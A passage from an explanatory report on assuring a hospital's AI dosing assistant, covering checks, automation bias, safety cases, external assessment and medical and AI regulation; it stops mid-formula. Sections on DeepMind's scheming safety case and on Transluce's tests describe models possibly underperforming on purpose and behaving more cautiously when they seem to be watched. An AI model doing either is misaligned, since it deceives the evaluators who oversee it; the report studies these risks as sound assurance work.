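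The 94 per cent figure comes from the shop tasks with GPT-OSS-20B, the larger model. With the rules in its checking step, this model completed 21.5 per cent of those tasks, but only 0.6 per cent without breaking a rule. When it acted directly, it completed 21.2 per cent. One bad action makes a whole task unsafe, so a check can stop most bad actions and still produce hardly any safe results. Most of the violations involved customer or order numbers the model had invented. Planning and checking also increased the amount of text the models processed by a factor of 2.0 to 2.8.

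These results are probably worse than a hospital would see. The models were weak at the tasks even without checks, and the same model proposed and checked each action, so it was likely to overlook its own mistakes. Sah and colleagues suggest having ordinary code reject any identifier that didn't come from an earlier lookup. This code adds almost no computation, whereas a reviewing model has to process the question, the passages and the answer again.

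### Automation bias

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output uncritically, means that a pharmacist may be most likely to miss the errors that the software has missed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced readers and from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced ones. The researchers had made up the suggestions, and 12 of the last 40 were wrong, so the figures don't predict what would happen with a real product. But they are a reason to doubt that a pharmacist who sees a green tick beside an answer will check it as well as one who doesn't.

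Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested whether warnings help. Participants played clinicians diagnosing a fictitious disease by judging whether an image had more dark or light cells. The task was easy, but the AI that advised them was consistently wrong in one direction. After classifying 60 images with its advice, participants classified another 25 alone, which showed whether they had picked up its bias.

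In the first experiment, with 175 students, some were told that the AI was wrong 20 per cent of the time, some that it was right 80 per cent of the time, and some nothing about its accuracy. Although the two figures are equivalent, emphasising the errors made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions and to pick up the AI's bias. In the second experiment, a general warning that AI can be wrong or biased also reduced the bias that people picked up. The third added a group that worked without AI. This group made fewer errors than people who had both the AI and the warning, so the warning only partly protected people from the AI's mistakes. The task was easy, however, so the AI could offer little help, and on harder questions its advice might be worth the extra errors.

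According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), five studies with 731 participants found that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task. Showing the exact line of the drug guide beside each dose should meet that condition. Making people commit to their own judgement before they see the AI's has worked more reliably, but three similar interventions failed in a study of psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence.

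In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans for a piece of writing. A prompt about the plan's assumptions reduced overreliance the most, although participants thought a different prompt was more helpful. The hospitals should therefore measure whether a remedy works instead of asking staff which one they prefer.

### How to measure a check

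The most direct way to measure a detection rate is to plant known errors. Pharmacists can change answers they know are right, for example by moving a decimal point, swapping the drug, replacing a child's dose with an adult's or deleting a warning. They should add real errors from the ward trial, because invented ones may be easier to catch. They should work in a test copy of the system so that no planted error can reach a patient.

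Every planted error should go through both checks, even if one has already stopped it, since otherwise nobody can count the errors that both miss. Estimating m precisely takes a large test. If the program misses 20 of 200 planted errors and the reviewing model misses 12 of those 20, the best estimate of m is 60 per cent, but the true figure could plausibly be from about 36 to 81 per cent. At that rate, the hospitals would need about 2,000 planted errors to collect 200 that the program misses.

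Detection rates for each kind of error matter more than the average. Even if the program catches all 20 planted errors that involve children, it could still be missing about one in seven errors of that kind.

Planted errors can test only for mistakes that someone has thought of. To find the rest, pharmacists need to read a random sample of the answers the checks passed, without seeing the checks' verdicts. With the checking program alone, 20 of the 9,330 answers that pass each day are wrong. A sample of 300 would contain no errors more than half the time, so one clean sample is weak evidence. Over 30 days of such samples, the pharmacists would find about 19 errors, enough to start seeing what kinds get through.

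Human reviewers need testing too. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision. The hospitals could record all three in tests with planted errors, then count how often a pharmacist changes a wrong decision to a right one and how often the reverse happens. If the two numbers are about equal, the software isn't making the pharmacist's decisions more accurate.

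All these measurements need repeating after every change to the model, the checks, the prompts or the drug guide. Even an unchanged check can have a new detection rate, because the rate depends on which errors the assistant makes. Suppose that 180 of the 200 daily errors are misplaced decimal points, all of which the program catches, and 20 are wrong drugs, all of which it misses. An update then cuts the misplaced decimal points to 20 and leaves the number of wrong drugs unchanged. The assistant now makes 40 errors a day, but the program's detection rate has fallen from 90 to 50 per cent, and 20 wrong answers a day still reach nurses.

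Norman and colleagues warn that companies sometimes change the models they host without announcing it. The hospitals should therefore test the checks with planted errors every week, and replace some of the errors each time so that nobody can tune the checks to pass.

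## Writing the safety case and having outsiders test it

The hospital now has a list of hazards, a required error rate, a set of checks and a way to measure how well they work. The chief pharmacist still has to judge whether this justifies using the assistant. In many industries, the person making such a decision reads a safety case. A British defence standard defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, for accepting the risks of using a system for a given purpose in a given setting.

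*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 in response to a reactor fire at Windscale. Offshore oil and gas producers adopted them after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and the construction industry did so after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. The regulator sets a goal, and the company decides how to meet it and must show that it has. This approach suits technologies that change faster than anyone can rewrite detailed rules.

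A safety case can also become paperwork that does not improve safety, as a review warned after the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. Habli and colleagues concede that industries adopted safety cases because the approach seemed sensible, without conclusive evidence that it works.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe the three parts of a safety case. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a particular thing. Evidence, such as a test report, establishes facts. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

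An author can easily leave out the argument, because the connection between the evidence and the claim often looks obvious. Suppose the hospital's checking program stops all 300 misplaced decimal points that pharmacists plant in a test. To claim that the program stops such errors on the ward, the hospital has to argue that the planted errors resemble the assistant's real ones, and that the program on the wards is the same as the test copy. Readers can dispute these assumptions only if the author has written them down.

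In safety engineering, a defeater is a reason to doubt a step in the argument. For example, if the pharmacists planted only tenfold errors, the test did not cover smaller ones, such as an answer that gives 15 milligrams instead of 10. The author can respond to a defeater by adding evidence, narrowing the claim, or recording the doubt as a risk that a named person has accepted.

### A safety case for the hospital's assistant

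The hospital's main claim might read, "On the general wards, from March to August, at most 1 in 10,000 answers that reach a nurse will contain a harmful error, and a nurse who gets no answer will have a dose within five minutes." This claim specifies a place, a period and two limits, and several smaller claims support it.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The hazard list covers the ways the assistant could injure a patient | The hazard analysis, and the nurses' own list | The wards work as the nurses described |
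| 2. Before any checks, at most 2.9 per cent of answers contain a harmful error | Pharmacists marked 1,000 answers and found 20 such errors | Nurses will ask similar questions |
| 3. At most 1 in 290 of those errors gets past every check | Pharmacists planted 870 errors, and the checks stopped them all | The planted errors resemble real ones |
| 4. A nurse who gets no answer has a dose within five minutes | A timed rehearsal with the assistant turned off | A pharmacist or deputy is on duty |
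| 5. The model in service is the one the hospital tested | Version records, and a contract that requires notice of changes | The developer reports every change |

Claim 2 is about the model's own behaviour, with the hospital's prompt and documents, and claim 3 is about the checks. They combine by multiplication:

e · s ≤ r

where e is the share of answers with a harmful error before the checks, s is the share of those errors that get past every check, and r is the required rate. Twenty errors in 1,000 answers is 2 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.9 per cent. The checks may then miss at most 0.0001 / 0.029 of the errors, or about 1 in 290. By the rule that n clean tests support a failure rate of about 3 / n, that takes 870 planted errors without a miss.

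If the model made half as many errors, the hospital would need half as many planted errors, or 435. If the hospital knew nothing about the model's error rate, it would have to assume that every answer might be wrong, and it would need 30,000. Evidence about the model is therefore useful even in a safety case that relies on outside checks.

Testing the whole assistant directly would also take about 30,000 answers, so splitting the claim in two greatly reduces the marking. But each of the two limits has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, so confidence in the result falls from 95 per cent to about 90 per cent. The case also depends on the planted errors resembling real ones, which is probably its weakest assumption.

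The hospital could not truthfully complete this case with the checking program alone. A program that catches 90 per cent of errors would miss about 87 of the 870. The author would discover this while writing claim 3, and the hospital would then have to add the other checks or have a pharmacist read every answer first.

### The whole-system argument from York

Habli and colleagues work at the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy. They call their argument BIG because they want it to be balanced, integrated and grounded. It weighs safety against other values such as privacy, joins the social and technical evidence, and builds on long-established safety engineering. It has four linked parts:

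- The ethics argument covers whether the benefits and risks fall fairly on the people affected, and whether those people keep enough control.
- The system argument covers hazards and safeguards in the setting where people use the AI, including what happens when someone uses it outside that setting.
- The purpose-specific model argument covers a model's data, training and tests for one job.
- The general-purpose model argument covers abilities that could be dangerous in many settings, and the guardrails on them.

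The hospital's rented model belongs in the last part. Habli and colleagues would let the case for its document search go in the purpose-specific part, because the search adapts a general model to one job.

The ethics argument is meant to rule out arrangements in which some people bear risk but get no benefit. The hospital's draft has a gap here, because an average of 1 harmful error in 10,000 answers could hide a much higher rate for children with kidney failure. The case needs a separate claim about them.

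The system argument exposes another gap. Habli and colleagues describe a study of how nurses give drugs by drip in intensive care. The written procedure requires a prescription first, but in an emergency a doctor may tell the nurse to start, and the doctor writes the prescription later. Software that requires an electronic prescription would remove that flexibility, and so would the hospital's planned check, which withholds an answer when the drug doesn't match the prescription.

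Habli and colleagues also want to trace each hazard to the model's training. Their example is a model that recommends treatment for sepsis, including drugs that raise blood pressure. A sudden change in the dose of these drugs can harm the patient. The original model recommended a large change in 35 per cent of the cases tested, while clinicians had made such a change in 3 per cent. The researchers cut the model's rate to 8 per cent by giving it information about dose changes and penalising large ones in training, but a hospital that rents its model can't retrain it this way.

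### The safety cases of frontier developers

Companies that build the most capable models and researchers who study how to control them have also written safety cases, but theirs address whether a model could cause a catastrophe, usually without reference to a particular workplace. One influential template offers four ways to argue that it could not: the model is unable to, outside controls would stop it, the model is trustworthy, or a credible AI adviser vouches for it.

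Habli and colleagues include this reasoning as the last part of their argument. They agree that some abilities, such as hiding behaviour during tests, are worrying wherever people use the model. But they would judge whether a use is safe only once someone has specified its setting.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) are more critical. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, they object that these "alignment safety cases" concentrate on the moment of release. Aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout the design, and a bird-strike test is only one step in showing that they are safe. Likewise, finding no dangerous behaviour in a finished model is only one step in showing that the model is safe.

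Feakins and colleagues also find that the research treats hazards inconsistently. Some researchers count only harms involving thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model that pursues the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when the damage reaches that size. They also point to a published template that supports the claim of "no risk of novel Cyberattack" directly with evidence, without an argument.

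Their broadest objection concerns the reason for using safety cases at all. Alignment researchers cite the record of safety cases in industries such as nuclear power, but Feakins and colleagues argue that the researchers can't rely on that record if they leave out the methods those industries use. This argument would be more persuasive if the record were better established. Habli, who co-wrote both papers, had already conceded that it is thin.

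Feakins and colleagues propose starting with a risk assessment, logging hazards from early development until the system is retired, and having a named person accept whatever risk remains. They sketch a safety case for two hazards: a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims, and a model that helps someone make weapons of mass destruction. They concede that many of the numerical methods of safety engineering may not work on these models, and that the industry lacks standards from which to derive requirements.

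Lee and colleagues provide the best answer to the complaint about timing, although they were not responding to it. An aircraft maker specifies what a part should do and then builds it, whereas an AI developer trains a network to predict text and finds out afterwards what it can do. Some hazards become visible only at that stage, so tests of the finished model have to count for more than they would for an engine. Nobody can calculate how a change in training data affects a model's tendency to deceive, whereas an engineer can calculate the effect of a thicker blade on an engine. Testers may also have no agreed right answers to compare with, and a supplier may update the model without notice.

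That justifies relying heavily on late tests, but not leaving training decisions, a hazard list or an argument out of the case. Lee and colleagues themselves keep the structure of claims, arguments and evidence, and add ways to revise a case as developers discover new abilities.

### What outsiders found in Google DeepMind's case

Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, which means that a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The case covered the model Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its main argument was roughly this:

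1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation.
2. Tests show that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
3. Therefore it cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues tested this argument from outside in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, working from the published paper and other public documents. DeepMind clarified the intended main claim before they began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

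The reviewers could not determine what system the safety case covered. "The model" might have meant the network alone, or the network with memory, tools, guardrails and other software. The case applied to "internal deployment", but the paper did not specify which teams would use the model, for what work or under whose supervision. Google has about 185,000 employees, some of whom maintain Android, Chrome and Search. A model that edits Chrome's code can do far more damage than one that summarises meetings, so without these details the reviewers could not judge how strong the evidence needed to be.

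The paper did not define severe harm either. The reviewers chose their own threshold, which was a loss above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident.

They disputed the first premise by citing accidents, in which nobody needed stealth. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that had passed the ordinary controls. It crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of at least $2 billion in Britain alone. Their other main example, a trading error that cost Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012, falls below their own threshold. The CrowdStrike accident still shows that ordinary oversight can miss a catastrophic change, but not how easily a model could get one through on purpose.

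The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that the model did badly on DeepMind's tests of stealth, but only weak support for the claim that it would lack this ability in real use. A model might underperform on purpose, and the version that staff use might have tools that the tested version lacked.

Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers give reviewers:

- the decision that the case supports, and a definition of the harm it rules out
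- a description of the system, its users and its surroundings
- the hazard analysis and the safety requirements that came from it
- how long the case stays valid, and what observation would end it sooner

They advise reviewers to list the ways the system could cause harm before reading the developer's list, so that it doesn't limit their thinking. Reviewers should also write counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the system is not safe enough. When evidence has to stay secret, the developer should at least disclose that it exists, explain its role, and show it to trusted reviewers where possible.

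The reviewers held the safety case to the standard for a deployment decision, but could not establish whether DeepMind had used it to make such a decision or had written it as research. They describe the gaps as typical of the field and praise DeepMind for publishing. Bloomfield helped create the method they used, so the review is not a neutral test of that method. However, the missing system description is a serious fault by any method. The hospital can avoid it by attaching its list of parts and its diagram of who controls what.

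### Four levels of assurance

Barrett and colleagues had almost no private information. Brundage and colleagues use a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to set out how much more a reader could conclude if assessors had better access. The level describes how much confidence a finding deserves. It does not measure safety, since an assessor could conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards are poor.

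| Level | Time and rough cost | Main access | What assessors could still miss | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Questions put to several versions of the model, with safety filters on and off; some internal documents and key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Achievable |
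| AAL-2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Some of the model's internal workings; samples of training records; past incidents; staff in several departments | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | All models in full, training data, and any process, decision or relevant employee | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
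| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, inspection of the computing hardware, and visits at short notice | Entirely new ways to evade the checks | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for developers of the most capable models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time, and their dates for reaching both depend on large investments.

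Access has improved since then. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving access like an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Access like an employee's could support a finding well above AAL-1, but the level also depends on what the assessors verify for themselves.

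Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites the attack on Hugging Face as a reason to give assessors this access. The attack arose too early in development for a pre-release test to catch. Apollo Research has an interest in this conclusion because it has taken steps to become an embedded evaluator, but the example supports the conclusion.

### When a finding should expire

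A finding can go out of date when a company adds a tool, loosens a filter or sends some users to a different model. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift.

They would therefore attach conditions to every finding, such as the model's version, its safety settings and the way customers access it. A significant change to any of these would suspend or downgrade the finding until someone reviewed it. Assessors would examine things that change slowly, such as how a company makes decisions, once or twice a year. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a review, and software would monitor day-to-day changes. There is no agreement yet on how large a change should cancel a finding.

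The hospital can decide this separately for each claim. If the model version changed, the hospital would suspend claims 2 and 3 in its safety case, because the number and kind of errors may have changed. Pharmacists would then read every answer until they had repeated the tests. Claim 4 would still hold, since the time a pharmacist takes to supply a dose doesn't depend on the model. If the night rota changed instead, the hospital would suspend claim 4 and keep claims 2 and 3.

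### Payment, scope and access

An assessor has reasons to be lenient with a company that pays for the assessment, chooses the questions and decides what to show. Brundage and colleagues cite the collapses of Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors who depend on a few large clients. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out that many AI assessors are small, which makes them vulnerable to the same dependence.

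The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, would forbid assessors from taking payment that depends on their findings or doing other significant business with the company. Brundage and colleagues think such rules are necessary but too weak, because an assessor may still want the next contract. Financial auditors often treat getting 10 or 15 per cent of their annual fees from one client as a threat to independence, but AI assessors have so few possible clients that many could not stay below that. Brundage and colleagues would prefer the money to come from a source other than the assessed company, and at AAL-3 they would require it. They wanted to see progress on this by the end of 2026.

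A narrow scope can make even an honest assessment useless. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites a New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. Brundage and colleagues would let assessors widen their inquiry as they learn more, and have them publish what they left out and why. Standard contracts would make it harder for a company to shop for a lenient assessor.

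Companies also control access to their buildings and files. Gyges objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives METR. Anthropic also keeps the right to remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material from published findings, but not to remove a finding because it is unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, expects those decisions to be political and commercial (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, September 2026).

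Brundage and colleagues propose that assessors draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors can, if a company refuses access without a good reason. They would send disputes to an independent mediator. An adverse conclusion gives a company a reason to cooperate only if customers, insurers or regulators act on it.

A company can also overwhelm an assessor with documents. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people.

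### Qualified and impartial assessors

Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the development team. Few people have that expertise. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc, and the UK Government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* lists quality, skills and access to information among the market's main problems. Brundage and colleagues propose a programme to accredit auditors and a body to oversee them. Until individual firms have enough expertise, a lead auditor could hire specialists and take responsibility for the whole report.

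The shortage makes impartiality harder, because the people who understand these models best have often worked for the companies, own shares in them or have friends there. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to someone who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that the appointment came after the investigation ended, and has said it takes no money from the leading AI companies. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from assessing Anthropic.

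These facts do not show that any of METR's findings is wrong, and METR disclosed the social ties itself. But readers cannot tell whether a friendship softened a judgement. Giving assessors a desk inside the company, which Edwards calls "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", improves their access but makes this problem worse.

Brundage and colleagues recommend public registers of interests, a waiting period for people who move between companies and auditors, and a ban on lead auditors holding shares directly in a company they assess. Recent employees could still help with narrow technical tasks. The AI Evaluator Forum wants each company to admit several assessors and let them publish their disagreements. Using several assessors protects well against the influence of one assessor's friendships, but less well if they all belong to the same small circle.

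### Whether the tests measure the right thing

A competent and impartial assessor can still run a misleading test. Jacob Steinhardt's team at Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, gave models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. The differences were small on average, but the models tended to be more cautious when the user seemed to work for an AI laboratory. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the user, but that of newer models no longer does, which makes the behaviour harder to detect.

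Chiodo's remedy is to sample what a model does when nothing indicates that it is being watched. Steinhardt told Krywko that random samples of ordinary use don't help anyone anticipate new problems. An assessor needs both samples of ordinary use, which show how the model behaves now, and deliberate tests, which can explore situations that have not yet arisen.

Brundage and colleagues add that assessors should write down their questions and pass marks before they see any results, and that companies should promise not to keep the test questions or train on them. Assessors can hide distinctive text in the questions to find out later whether a company broke this promise. They should also confirm that the system they tested matches the one in service. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building each assessment around a developer's specific safety claims and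 trying to verify or disprove them. This makes it easier to notice when a test has little to do with the claim.

### Assessing a developer and assessing a hospital

None of these assessments would establish that one hospital uses a model safely. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes an imaginary workplace support chatbot. An employee types that she feels overwhelmed. A database adds her recent messages about deadlines and late nights, another firm's software classifies the case as a crisis, and a language model writes a reply suited to one. A formal report then goes on her file. An assessor who examined only the language model would find nothing wrong, and examining only the finished chatbot would reveal the report but not which part had caused it.

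*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested this kind of effect on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. Conditions of use, such as the evidence the model received, explained more of the variation in every safety measure than model family did. A written test is much simpler than work on a hospital ward, but the result suggests that a developer's reputation is a poor basis for choosing a product.

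An assessment of the developer can still supply evidence that a hospital cannot collect. Assessors at AAL-2 would check that the model they examined is the one customers receive, repeat some of the developer's own tests, and see records of past incidents. The hospital could cite their report in support of claim 5, after checking that the report covers the version and service it rents and that the report's conditions still hold. The report could not supply the error rate in claim 2, the miss rate in claim 3 or the five-minute figure in claim 4.

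For those, the hospital needs someone to assess its own wards. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) proposes that such an assessment should cover the system from beginning to end, including how it was built, how it is run and what results it produces. It should give assessors clear instructions, use a method shown to work, and end in concrete recommendations. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says that outside assessment complements a developer's internal safety work but can't replace it. Likewise, an assessor who visits the hospital for a week can't take over the pharmacists' weekly tests.

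The 36 hospitals that share the assistant could assess one another. A visiting pharmacist would know the work, be employed by a different hospital, and notice practical problems, such as the printed drug guide being kept in an office that is locked at night. The visitors would need a specialist to examine the search software. They would also share a bias in favor of the product, because all 36 hospitals have already chosen it, so the team should include a pharmacist from a hospital that turned it down.

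## Meeting the rules of governments and regulators

A safety case that satisfies the chief pharmacist may not meet legal requirements. The hospital also has to find out which rules apply to its assistant, and that depends on what each rule regulates.

| A rule can attach to | Example | What it can reach | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A use | The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses | Harm that depends on the setting, such as unfair rejection of job applicants | Dangerous uses that lawmakers didn't list |
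| A product | Medical device law | Errors in a finished product sold for a stated purpose | A nurse who asks a general chatbot about a dose |
| A model | The EU's duties for general-purpose models | Abilities that carry over to every product built on the model | Errors caused by a ward's documents, tools or staffing |
| A company | California's SB 53 | Security, honesty and the use of models inside the company | Whether a customer's product is safe |

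A single product can fall under several sets of rules. For example, the hospital's assistant may be a medical device, and the company that supplies its model may have duties of its own.

### Medical approval in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The agency judges that intent largely by the maker's own claims. A company that sells a general chatbot and makes no medical claims can therefore stay outside the device rules, even if nurses regularly ask the chatbot about doses.

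The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 also excludes some software that advises health professionals. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, and the professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they need not rely primarily on the software. There is a reasonable case for excluding the hospital's assistant if it shows the guide's passage and the patient's weight beside every dose. The case is weaker in an emergency, when a nurse has no time to read them, and FDA guidance is stricter about time-critical decisions for this reason.

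The exclusion is based on the assumption that professionals who can check a recommendation will do so. In the mammogram experiment, even very experienced readers followed wrong suggestions, which is a reason to doubt that assumption. If the assistant qualifies for the exclusion, the FDA won't review it, and the hospital's own safety case may be the only assessment.

Software that counts as a device usually reaches the market by one of these routes, although the FDA exempts many low-risk devices from review:

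- In a 510(k) submission, the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale.
- In a De Novo request, the maker of a new type of device shows that general rules and some special controls are enough to manage a low or moderate risk.
- In premarket approval, which applies to the riskiest devices, the maker must supply scientific evidence of safety and effectiveness, often from clinical trials.

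Since 2022, US law has let the FDA approve some future changes to a medical device in advance. The maker submits a plan that describes the changes, how it will test them and what they could affect. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission. This suits a company that retrains its own model on new data, but not one that uses another company's model and learns of an update on the day it arrives.

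### Medical approval in Europe

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 sorts devices into classes by risk. Software that informs decisions about treatment is in class IIa or higher. It is in class IIb if those decisions could seriously harm someone's health, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Read literally, the rule puts software that calculates doses of dangerous drugs in class III.

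The maker of a device in class IIa or higher needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved to inspect devices and their makers. The maker chooses and pays the notified body.

Under EU guidance, software that only stores or searches information is not a medical device. A program that finds the right page of a drug guide is therefore probably not one, but a program that calculates a dose for a specific patient probably is. Moving that calculation from the language model to ordinary software makes the assistant safer, but doesn't take it outside medical device regulation.

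A hospital that builds a device for its own patients can avoid the certificate only if no equivalent product on the market meets those patients' needs and the hospital does not transfer the device to another legal entity. The 36 hospitals that share the assistant could fail the second condition unless they all belong to one organisation.

Great Britain still regulates medical devices under regulations from 2002, which follow older EU law. These let manufacturers put much medical software in the lowest class and declare its compliance themselves. Software in higher classes needs a certificate from an approved body, the British counterpart of the EU's notified bodies. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, the UK regulator, has said it intends to move many of these products into higher classes. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules.

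An English hospital has its own duties, whichever class the product is in. NHS England's standard DCB0160 requires an organisation that deploys health software to keep a log of hazards and write a clinical safety case, under the supervision of a clinical safety officer who is a registered clinician. A companion standard, DCB0129, places similar duties on the maker. DCB0160 is more relevant than device law to the question the chief pharmacist has to answer, because it covers how this hospital will use the software.

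### The EU AI Act's high-risk duties

The EU AI Act adds a second set of rules. An AI system is high-risk under the Act if it is a product, or the safety component of a product, that a notified body must already assess under laws such as the Medical Device Regulation. A system can also be high-risk because it has a use listed in the Act, such as recruiting staff, assessing creditworthiness or triaging emergency patients. Advising nurses about doses isn't on the list, so the hospital's assistant would be high-risk only as a medical device.

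The Act calls whoever develops a system and puts it on the market, or into service under its own name, the provider. The provider of a high-risk system must:

- manage its risks throughout its life
- control the quality of the data used to train and test it
- keep technical documentation and build in automatic logs
- give the organisations that use it clear instructions
- design it so that people can oversee it and stop it
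- make it accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose

The Act requires that the people overseeing a system be able to guard against automation bias. The hospital, as the user, must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent staff, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If the hospital instead uses a general-purpose product for a high-risk purpose, it can itself become the provider and take on all of a provider's obligations.

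The AI Act requires an outside check for only some high-risk systems. For a medical device, an outside assessor called a notified body examines the Act's requirements together with the device rules. For most uses on the Act's high-risk list, the provider assesses its own system and signs a declaration, though some biometric systems need a notified body. A provider may also decide that a system serving a listed use poses no significant risk because it only does a narrow task, such as sorting documents. The provider has to record that judgement but doesn't need anyone to approve it first.

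The text adopted in 2024 applies these duties to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, because the technical standards weren't ready. A month later it proposed that medical devices follow the Act mainly through their own sector's rules. A hospital should check the current text in the EU's Official Journal before relying on either pair of dates in a contract.

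### Aviation as a comparison

Aviation regulators certify an aircraft as a whole, and the evidence they demand for each part depends on what would happen if it failed. A failure that would destroy the aircraft must be extremely improbable, which in practice means about once in a billion flight hours. Software whose failure has no effect on safety needs hardly any evidence. Regulators would therefore demand little of a language model that edits cabin announcements, but would apply their strictest requirements to one that sets the flaps.

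Under DO-178C, aviation's main software standard, engineers trace requirements to the code that implements them. Nobody can do this with a trained network, because no particular weight corresponds to a particular requirement. Regulators have responded by starting with modest uses. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set out an incremental approach in its 2024 roadmap for AI safety. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency sorts AI systems by whether they assist people, work alongside them or act with more autonomy, and it began with guidance for the less autonomous ones. It proposed its first detailed AI rules in November 2025. The EU's AI Act largely leaves aircraft to aviation law.

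Judging a part by the effect of its failure would suit the hospital too. An assistant that only explains a dose calculated by ordinary software needs less evidence than one that writes the dose itself. Medical device law has risk classes, but they depend more on the maker's stated purpose for the whole product than on how its parts fit together.

### The EU's duties for general-purpose models

Medical and aviation approvals apply to finished products, so they can't address a dangerous ability that appears in a developer's laboratory. The AI Act also has rules for general-purpose models, which began to apply on 2 August 2025. Developers must keep technical documentation, publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. They must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and can't do, which should help the maker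 of a hospital assistant.

The EU AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, including through adversarial testing, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A code of practice published in July 2025 gives developers a way to show that they comply. The code asks for independent outside evaluators but allows exceptions, for example when a developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. Signing is voluntary. Meta declined, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

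Under the 2024 text of the EU AI Act, the European Commission could begin fining developers of general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, so outside verification does not require the developer's consent.

### What California's SB 53 requires

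California's law attaches to companies. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to a developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, and keeps its heaviest duties for those with annual revenues above $500 million. A common estimate of training computation is

C ≈ 6 · N · D

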